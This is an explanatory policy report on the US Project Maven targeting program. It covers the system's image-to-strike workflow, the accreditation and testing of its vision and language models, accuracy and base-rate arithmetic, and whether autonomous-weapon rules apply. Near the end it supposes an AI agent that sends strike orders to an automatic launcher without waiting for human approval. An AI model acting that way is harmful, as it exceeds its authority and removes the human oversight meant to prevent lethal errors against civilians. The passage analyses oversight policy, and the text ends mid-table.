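# Project Maven and the US debate over testing military targeting AI

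## What Project Maven does and who runs it

Project Maven is a US Defense Department program, begun in April 2017, that applies machine learning to military intelligence. It started with drone video. The military recorded far more footage than its analysts could watch, so Maven's founders wanted software that would find vehicles, buildings and people in the footage and mark them for a human to look at. The name now covers much more, including software that US officials credit with speeding up the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

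People use "Maven" for several things. NGA Maven is a set of computer-vision models, programs trained on labelled pictures to detect objects in satellite and drone imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery and location data, runs it. Maven Smart System (MSS) is a software platform built by the data-analytics company Palantir. Its users see the models' detections on a map beside other intelligence, manage targets and pass them to the units that fire. MSS has included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, since late 2024. The distinction matters for testing because each part can fail in its own way. For example, a vision model, which has no part in choosing the bomber, may mistake a truck for a missile launcher.

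### One target, from image to strike

Most public information on how MSS handles a target comes from exercises and demonstrations. In one, held at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in summer 2020, an AI program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank, and prompted soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to a Bloomberg feature excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

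Project Maven's process starts with a satellite image, either an optical image or a radar image, which can be taken at night and through cloud. Someone decides beforehand where to point the sensor, and anything outside the frame is missing from every later step. Anything that moves after the satellite passes will be in the wrong place on the map.

Vision models then search the image and mark what they find with a box and a label. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer with the corps, described one part of NGA Maven that searches hundreds of kilometers at once for classes of equipment such as missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. People choose which algorithms to run. The models can miss a tank, label something harmless as one, or encounter an object for which they have no class. Soldiers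 told Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and that the developers then improved it. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, presents this as a success for quick cooperation between soldiers and engineers, which it was, but it also means that the soldiers discovered the weakness while using the system.

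MSS then combines the detection with the command's other data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes that figure from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Possible inputs include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult such sources in separate systems, sometimes on paper. The typical mistake at this stage is to match a detection, which may itself be correct, with the wrong information, such as an intercepted call from another vehicle or a database entry that describes what a building housed years ago.

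Analysts then accept or reject each detection, and developers use their answers to improve later models. The targeting staff check the accepted detections against documents the commander has already approved: a list of the targets most worth hitting, standards that a target must meet, and guidance on how to attack it. Probasco describes this step as filtering down to the lawful, valid targets. Reviewers can misread an image. They can also accept the machine's label without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. They also work under time pressure. Army leaders hope that units with MSS will make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people did that, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

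Detections that will become targets go to Target Workbench, a tool in MSS, where they are ranked by priority. A bad ranking sends weapons to the wrong place first and takes attention from the target that mattered. MSS also pairs targets with weapons. An algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or launchers, and the user compares them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one. The algorithm can rank a poor choice first if it uses outdated figures or leaves out a factor that matters more than speed, such as the size of the blast.

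Finally, a person orders the strike, and the software sends the order to the Army's artillery fire-control system or, over a data link, to an air operations center. The corps used both routes in an exercise in January 2023. Its staff sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and to an air operations center, after which a B-52 dropped live bombs at Fort Liberty. If the coordinates are wrong at this point, the weapon will land in the wrong place, and civilians may have arrived since the target was last observed. After the strike, analysts use new imagery to judge the damage.

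Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed much of this sequence in a public demonstration in March 2026. He turned an object into a detection with "left click, right click, left click", as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Stanley said people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Ending that removes copying errors, which Probasco rightly counts as a gain. It may also mean that people look at a target fewer times, though it is unknown how often those repeat looks caught errors.

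Probasco classes MSS as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. Officials describe its use the same way. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." His assurance about practice does not specify how much a reviewer sees, or for how long, before deciding. Whether US policy should treat such software as a weapon is a separate question.

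### What the language models add

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, onto classified networks. In MSS, language models work through a Palantir layer with several tools. According to CSIS, users can ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants that draw on their organization's data, and build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

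None of this amounts to a chatbot running the war, a picture that spread after the first strikes on Iran. Defense One (2026) corrected it by pointing out that Claude was one component of the larger MSS. The component may still be an important one. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That is one anonymous estimate, and it concerns speed. (The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over terms of use and has signed agreements with other suppliers.)

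Evaluators can check a vision model by comparing its detections with pictures that experts have labelled and counting the mistakes. This method doesn't work for a language model's paragraph on an enemy commander's intentions, because there is no labelled correct answer to compare it with.

Three terms for checking these systems also have distinct meanings. *Test and evaluation* means measuring how a system performs, in the laboratory and in realistic use, and judging whether that is good enough. *Assurance* is the whole body of evidence and argument that a system will behave as required in its intended use. For MSS, that would have to cover the data feeds and the reviewers' training as well as the models. *Accreditation* is an official finding that a model, and the way its makers built and tested it, meets a set standard. A model can be accredited without anyone having made the assurance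 case for the larger system that uses it. NGA announced an accreditation scheme, AGAIM, in 2024.

### Who runs it

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Maven in 2017 by signing a memo that created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. He put Marine Colonel Drew Cukor in charge. The team was part of the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it soon after.

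In 2022 the Pentagon divided the program. NGA took operational control of the imagery part that December, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, took the rest, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In practice CDAO paid for the MSS licenses and managed the text-based functions, while NGA produced the vision models. On 7 November 2023 NGA Maven became a program of record, meaning an approved acquisition program with its own place in the defense budget. (The same inspectors found in February 2026 that NGA still had no formal process for prioritizing and standardizing Maven's AI capabilities.)

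On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a further change, moving MSS, but not the rest of Maven, to CDAO. The text, which DefenseScoop quoted in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), transfers the platform's administration, oversight and support from NGA to a program office in CDAO. It also makes the under secretariat for research and engineering, instead of NGA, the authorizing official for MSS and its commercial cloud. An authorizing official accepts the security risk of running a system on government networks, which is a different decision from accrediting a vision model, although people use similar words for both. Feinberg also moved the MSS contracts to an existing Army agreement and set the end of September as the deadline for making MSS its own program of record.

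The vision models appear to have stayed with NGA. Manson read the memo as changing nothing, in theory, for NGA's own Maven, but said this needed checking. Five weeks after the memo, NGA's director told Congress that the agency's analysts use computer vision "like those within the Maven program" (Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*), which is consistent with Manson's reading but does not confirm it.

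The transfer of MSS has happened at least in part. By August CDAO had an MSS program director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment DefenseScoop covered in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Whether MSS met the September deadline remains unconfirmed. In August a Pentagon official would say only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". The outcome matters because Feinberg had written that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards".

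On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The office supports MSS. Existing programs were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a presidential order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. It changes no existing regulation and marks no technical advance. The renaming coincided with a loss of public information. The office's redesigned website lists only its two top officials. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Solsbury no longer directs MSS. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who does.

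### Scale and combat use

NGA's director put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Every combatant command, a headquarters that runs US operations for a region or function, has the system. Many users do not choose targets. MSS now also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, so the user count is a poor guide to how many people review detections.

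The best-known figure on how MSS affects targeting comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco found that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it measures efficiency but does not include the rate of mistaken targets for either group.

US aircraft carried out more than 85 air strikes on seven facilities in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Central Command used computer vision to help narrow down the targets, as Schuyler Moore, then its chief technology officer, disclosed in an interview for Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*.

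The campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was much larger. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later counted over 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first-day figure is about three times that average, and planners had presumably prepared many of those targets beforehand. It measures strikes carried out, not how fast Maven finds new targets. Comparisons with the past are also imprecise. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before MSS, while Cooper called the effort nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq.

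Senior officials said that MSS identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The article also reports the strike on a primary school in Minab that killed over 170 people. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. These accounts establish that MSS had a large role, but they do not give the share of the 13,000 targets that began as a machine detection or the number of detections that reviewers rejected.

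## How Maven's models are tested and accredited

Maven had its own test staff before NGA set up an accreditation scheme. Anna Rubinstein directed test and evaluation for the program as a contractor, then became NGA's first chief of responsible AI. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, she said the job meant working out how to test data, models, whole systems, and the teams of people and machines that use them. A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. For example, a vision model can do well on labelled pictures while its users accept too many of its mistakes. NGA has not published Maven's results at any level. Public information includes an outline of the accreditation scheme and many figures on speed, but very few on accuracy.

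### The accreditation scheme

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced AGAIM (pronounced "A-game") as a pilot on 30 August 2024. He linked it to positive identification, the reasonable certainty that an object is what the military takes it to be and is lawful to attack. He said that if the models are bad, the result might be "an apology on the part of our nation or an alliance" (Via Satellite, 2024).

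NGA (2024) defined accreditation in its launch notice as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This definition concerns procedures more than the model's score. An assessor applying it might ask whether the developers kept their test images separate from the training images, and whether the test images included snow. A developer could meet both conditions and still report a mediocre score. SpaceNews reported at the launch that the guidelines would cover performance and accuracy, but NGA has published no criteria and no minimum score.

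Developers must apply for accreditation. In May 2025 Whitworth invited the whole GEOINT community to do so, and in 2026 NGA began inviting companies directly. The applicant's main document appears to be the NGA model card, for which the agency wrote its own criteria. According to *AI System Disclosures*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, model cards generally cover intended uses and predictable misuses, training and evaluation data, known caveats, and performance under different conditions and with different instruments. For a launcher detector, the performance information would be the most useful. If a card gave separate scores for radar and optical images, and for desert and snow, a commander in Poland could see whether anyone had tested the model in winter conditions like those there. NGA's template is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires such a breakdown.

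NGA assigned Mark Munsell to oversee AGAIM when it made him chief AI officer, but it has not said who signs an accreditation, what happens to a model that fails, or how long an approval lasts.

The effect of passing accreditation is also vague. Whitworth said that accreditation would "enable decentralized innovation", which presumably means that one organization could adopt another's model without repeating the whole evaluation. NGA has published no rule that Maven may use only accredited models, and it seems that no such rule applied in 2025. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) announced that NGA had accredited two models, one that NGA Maven uses and one from another intelligence agency or partner. Maven's models were by then producing millions of detections a day.

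In the same speech Whitworth promised to make the process "swift and repeatable", unlike an "onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval for running software on government networks. His aim is reasonable because developers retrain vision models often, and an approval that took a year would apply to a version no longer in use. But a retrained model can be worse than the one before it, and NGA has not said whether retraining ends an accreditation. If accreditation mainly covers the developer's procedures, it could carry over to each new version, and detecting a worse one would depend largely on the developer rerunning the tests every time.

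NGA tried to widen the accreditation scheme in 2026. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a "computer vision model accreditation campaign" that invited companies into a 90-day process. Firms that passed could gain an advantage in bidding for contracts, because buyers would regard their models as vetted for operational use. According to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), the campaign ran through 21 July. Ninety days before that is 22 April, so the 90 days may be the length of the whole campaign rather than the time needed to accredit one model. NGA has not announced how many companies entered or passed, and the latest public count of accredited models is still two.

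The campaign covered computer vision only. At the pilot's launch, Whitworth told reporters that it was more about visual models than language models, although DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reported that it would also address generative AI. NGA has not announced an accreditation for any of the language models in MSS. NGA's broader AI rules were also unfinished in May 2026, when its director said the agency was still "working to finalize" an AI framework that would include governance, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

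Alongside AGAIM, NGA runs a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT. Developers and users take different versions, which NGA first taught in April and May 2024. The lessons follow a model from requirements through data and testing to deployment. At the end, students join an imaginary red team, a group whose job is to find a system's faults, and work through three rounds of a problem that changes each time. They also sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. In June 2024 the course was compulsory for NGA's data and digital innovation directorate and optional for everyone else at the agency. NGA planned to offer it more widely. A trained user may be quicker to doubt a bad detection, but NGA has not published the share of Maven's users who have taken the course or any measurements of whether its graduates catch more errors.

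### Testing in exercises

The XVIII Airborne Corps tests the larger system in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which produced the Fort Liberty demonstrations. Probasco describes the exercises as operational tests as well as training. The corps starts with simulations and works up to units firing live rounds at practice targets, with developers, testers and evaluators taking part. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers soon had to use each new version. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed the software suppliers, added and dropped companies partly based on the soldiers' feedback.

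This kind of testing can expose problems that a laboratory misses, such as a slow data link or a confusing screen. It also gives soldiers practice in distrusting the software. According to a passage of Probasco's study quoted in Via Satellite, some soldiers purposely switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. A human check ought to work this way, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem. Exercise organizers have a list of where the practice targets are, so they can count the misses afterwards, but nobody has such a list in a war.

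The published results are about efficiency. The corps's 20-person cell is the best-known case, and Whitworth said that another exercise had cut the time one unit took between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps early in the series, judged the developers on targeting efficiency rather than software milestones. This gave them freedom to change course, and it probably helps explain why people quote the efficiency results. Live fire is also a limited test of identification, since a range has to be clear of civilians before anyone shoots.

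NGA has also worked with the corps on models that soldiers build themselves. NGA says that in a field test of GAMBLER, a separate NGA system that finds objects in unclassified video and still images, the team collected data, built a model on the spot and sent its detections to several other systems. Whitworth said that training such a model takes hours or days instead of months. At that speed, an accreditor could hardly test each model before use and could at most approve the method for building them.

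### What is known about accuracy

The best-known figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report that soldiers in the corps correctly recognized a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven doing far worse in snow. These figures are out of date because developers have since retrained the models many times. They are also hard to interpret. "Recognizing a tank 60% of the time" could mean that the model found 60% of the tanks, or that 60% of the things it called tanks were tanks, and the difference matters a great deal for targeting.

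*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. A model learns from its training images, and a tank without a turret may not resemble any of them. The remedy is more data, and training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

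In the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, US staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, according to Bateman and Manson (2026) in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The models then began to find vehicles in the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. The episode supports the program's defenders, who value quick repair, but it also means that the first models were poor at the start of a war in a place their builders had not prepared for. In a more recent example from Manson, engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on Chinese ships. In demonstrations, the algorithms sometimes recognized a Chinese destroyer. She says that automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful, partly because of late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different aircraft.

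NGA gives a much more favorable account. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements that its models now match or beat people's accuracy in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. If this is true of the current models, the 2024 comparison no longer holds. But NGA doesn't give a score, describe the test images or say which people the models were compared with, so outsiders can't check the agency's claim.

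When officials do give numbers, they measure speed. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that everybody wants a report card and that the best measure of a year is how quickly the models run. On that measure, Maven improved by 80% in about a year. In *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026), then NGA's deputy director, told Congress that Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Speed is a strange measure to choose for a program whose director called positive identification a "no-fail mission". The likeliest reason for not giving error rates is secrecy, because an enemy who knew them would know where to hide, but without them outsiders can't judge how good the models are.

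### Why a good test score can mislead

Whitworth compared Maven's task with that of the cameras that match travelers to their passports at US airports. A traveler's face fills about 80% of the picture, he said, while an object that NGA must identify from space fills about 0.02%. Nearly all of a satellite image shows something other than the target, which greatly affects how likely an alert is to be correct.

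In a hypothetical example, a model examines 100,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects, which produces 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. The model has classified about 99% of all the objects correctly, but only about 8% of its alerts are right.

If the developers had tested the same model on 100 launchers and 100 other objects, the same error rates would have produced 90 true alerts and one false one, so 99% of its alerts would have been right. A smaller share is right in the field because launchers are much rarer there, even though the model's error rates are the same. If snow also reduced the share of launchers it finds to 60% and doubled its false-flag rate to 2%, it would produce 60 true alerts and 1,998 false ones in the field, and 3% of its alerts would be right.

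The first model is still useful because it has reduced 100,000 objects to 1,089, which is few enough for people to look at. Suppose a reviewer keeps 95% of the real launchers and rejects 90% of the false alarms, and a second sensor, perhaps a radar satellite, then confirms 90% of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 5% of the other objects.

| Stage | Real launchers left | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are right |
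|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| After human review | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After a second sensor | 77 | 5 | 94% |

The two checks turn a poor list into a fairly good one, but lose 23 of the 100 launchers. Five objects on the final list are still not launchers, and one of them could be a fuel truck with a family beside it.

The improvement depends on careful checking. At the thousand decisions an hour the Army hopes for, a cell would go through all 1,089 alerts in a little over an hour. If haste or automation bias meant that reviewers rejected only half the false alarms, 25 would pass the radar check instead of five, and about a quarter of the final list would be wrong. The arithmetic also assumes that the radar makes its mistakes independently. If the remaining false alarms were decoys that the radar confirmed as often as real launchers, the share of correct alerts would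 stay at 46% after the radar check.

Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he looks for several overlapping sources before he trusts an identification, and that NGA was running at least three tests of models that combine different kinds of data. Putting real numbers in the table would require Maven's false-alarm rate, the rarity of the targets in each search, and the rate at which reviewers reject bad detections, none of which is public.

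### What the inspectors general examined

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, have seen material that outsiders cannot, but their public findings on Maven concern management. In January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on four Maven contracts, three with ECS Federal and one with Carnegie Mellon University. According to Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds*, the inspectors found that the Maven team had monitored its contractors properly, with daily contact and detailed weekly meetings, but had not written its methods down. They worried that oversight would lapse as staff changed and the program grew.

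The inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon issued a joint evaluation on 10 February 2026. The full report is classified. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General's unclassified summary, the inspectors aimed to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its own operations and fielded it to the military. They found that NGA had made "significant progress" on both, in accordance with department policies. This is the best independent evidence in the program's favor, and the inspectors' classified access gives it some weight. However, the summary contains no judgment on the accuracy of the models.

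The evaluators said the lack of a formal process for prioritizing and standardizing AI capabilities was outside their scope, but their only recommendation was that NGA write down such a process and follow it, with milestones, a plan for sustaining the capabilities, and a way for users to submit needs and get them addressed. The complaint resembles the one from 2022, although the earlier report was about contracts and a different office ran Maven then. Without a settled way to standardize its models, an agency will find it harder to hold them all to the same test.

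The recommendation is still listed publicly as open for the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's secondary name.) On 29 June 2026 the same office began a follow-up on open AI recommendations from five reports, including the one on Maven. The objective stated in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) is to determine the status of those recommendations. Unless the inspectors revise that objective, as they reserved the right to do, they will establish whether NGA has written down its process but will not review Maven's error rates.

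## What US policy requires and how far it covers Maven

Three documents set out what the United States expects of military AI: the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles of 2020, its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and an international Political Declaration. All three call for testing, but none sets a maximum error rate for targeting models. The principles and the declaration clearly cover software like Maven, but they are short and general. The directive's testing rules are detailed but apply only to weapon systems, and the Pentagon has not made clear publicly whether Maven is part of one.

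### The principles and the declaration

The secretary of defense adopted the principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, restates all five:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
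- **Traceable:** relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

Finding missile launchers in radar images is a well-defined use, and testers can assemble a set of images to test it. The "reliable" principle is harder to apply to a language model that answers whatever an officer types. The Pentagon could comply by approving narrower uses, such as summarizing intelligence reports, and testing each one. It is unknown whether it has done so for MSS.

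The principles are department policy, so a secretary can change them without Congress, and they set no penalty for a program that doesn't meet them. The directive gives CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering the job of turning them into "concrete, testable requirements". CDAO has also run MSS since the 2026 transfer, so it helps write the requirements for its own system.

The 2020 principles appear to remain in force, but on weaker footing than before. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. A passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" rejects ideologically tuned models and supplier limits on lawful military use. The passage does not mention reliability or testing, and it neither repeals nor reaffirms the principles.

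The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding, and no body enforces it. Its definition of AI includes recognizing patterns and generating recommendations, so it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls for rigorous testing and assurance throughout a capability's life cycle. If a system keeps learning or updating, the declaration says states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

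Two other measures fit Maven better than anything in the 2020 principles. Under the first, states should train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Under the second, senior officials should oversee military AI with high-consequence applications, including applications that are not weapons. The United States therefore asked other governments to have senior officials oversee a wider range of systems than its own directive requires senior officials to review.

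The US government's current position on the declaration is unclear. Neither the January strategy nor the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mentions it. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June to set policy for AI in national security and replace a Biden-era memorandum.

### What the directive demands

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current text in January 2023. One official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to an article carried by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) largely agreed. They said the update made the review process usable by adding a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

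The directive's best-known rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", which makes some sense because a ship's crew facing incoming missiles has seconds to act, while the planners of an air campaign may have days. But a tester can't measure compliance without knowing what level of judgment a given use requires.

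The testing rules require weapon systems to go through verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. Developmental and operational tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. For systems with AI, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Any change after the first operational test needs appropriate testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The system's owner must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Moving a vision model from desert to snow, for example, would call for them.

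All of this is supposed to give "sufficient confidence" that the system works and that failures are rare and limited. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If these thresholds exist and the directive covers Maven, they would be the closest thing to a pass mark for the system.

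Autonomous weapons face a further hurdle. Three senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check the test plans or results, the legal review, the training and the design of the controls. The directive exempts:

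- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms, or uncrewed vehicles and vessels by engaging equipment rather than people;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

In urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. That waiver clause does not extend to the section on testing.

The directive binds everyone in the department, but outsiders can see little of its enforcement. *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials had since refused to discuss individual systems.

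The text may be out of date. NSPM-11 gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update, and ordered annual reviews. The update's release is unconfirmed, so the 2023 version is the latest one whose contents are certain.

### Does the directive cover Maven?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Officials describe a workflow in which Maven recommends targets, a person chooses one, and another system or crew fires. By that account, Maven is not an autonomous weapon system and needs no senior review.

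It is harder to tell whether the testing rules apply to MSS, and that question matters more here. The rules also cover semi-autonomous weapon systems, which the directive says may use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank the ones selected. That is close to a description of MSS. But the passage begins with the words "weapon systems that employ autonomy", and the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

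It refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a "weapon system" as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency. A rocket battery doesn't need MSS, because it can fire on coordinates that arrive by radio, and MSS also handles logistics and budgets. Read naturally, then, the definition doesn't cover the platform as a whole. The argument is weaker for the tools within MSS that rank targets, pair them with launchers and send the order.

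Under this reading, the testing requirement could, oddly, depend on where a model runs. A target-recognition model built into a missile launcher would have to pass realistic tests against an adapting enemy, but the directive might not require any test if the same model ran in separate software and sent the same coordinates to the same launcher.

Passing targets electronically to a weapons unit does not by itself change the classification. If an officer has chosen a particular launcher at a particular place, the data link only transmits that decision. The classification would be the same if the officer approved a list of 40 individual objects in a minute, because the directive sets no minimum decision time or amount of information. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on the department's intent that the weapon engage only targets an operator has selected, and a reviewer who approves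 everything on the screen still counts as having selected those targets.

The case would be different if a commander authorized strikes on a category of targets, such as all launchers of one type within an area, and the software then matched each new detection to a rocket battery that fired automatically. Under the directive, a general class or specific type of target is not a "specific target group", so no operator would have selected the targets. The combined system would be autonomous and would need senior approval unless one of the exemptions applied. Separately, combatant commanders must not modify an exempt weapon to work this way without that approval.

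No public evidence shows Maven working like this, but the January strategy moves in that direction. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An agent that sends orders to an automatic launcher without waiting for a person would change the classification, while one that only drafts orders for a person to approve would not.

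### Should the definitions change?

The present definitions apply the strictest control to the decision to use force on a particular target, which is sensible. A wider definition of autonomous weapons could require three of the Pentagon's busiest officials to review every new version of a targeting program. Developers have retrained Maven's models overnight, and a senior review each time would either delay useful fixes or become a formality. The law of war and the military's ordinary targeting procedures also apply regardless of how the software is classified.

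The first argument for revising the directive is that when a reviewer has strong automation bias, the software in effect chooses the targets, yet the directive treats this the same as careful human selection. The term "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, has a related weakness. It clearly covers a missile that homes in on the wrong truck, but less clearly covers staff who deliberately approve a strike on that truck because the software mislabelled it as a launcher.

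Human Rights Watch raised the separate problem that it is unclear who decides whether a system needs review. The text partly answers this by requiring the heads of military departments and defense agencies to submit the systems that need approval, and a working group advises them when they ask. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are also supposed to make programs document why a weapon is exempt. The organization that wants a system therefore first judges whether it needs review, and a program that decides its software is not a weapon does not have to document an exemption.

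The arguments for the current definitions are good reasons to exempt Maven from senior review, but much weaker reasons to exempt it from the testing rules. The Pentagon could extend those rules to any software that proposes or ranks targets for attack, whether a person or a machine fires the weapon, while reserving senior review for autonomous weapons.

Several people pressed for changes in 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), published in Just Security, called for an update instead, on the ground that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published six questions to Hegseth about the planned revision, including how it would prevent friendly fire from autonomous or AI-enabled systems. NSPM-11, which ordered the revision, contains no instructions on definitions and calls for the "deliberate adoption"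 of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which is compatible with a broader or narrower scope.

### Maven against each requirement

The table lists the main clauses alongside the public evidence. The directive's clauses apply only if Maven counts as part of a weapon system.

| Requirement | Public evidence that Maven meets it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, responsible: judgment and care | Analysts accept or reject detections; officials say that people make the final decision | Time spent on each decision; share of detections rejected |
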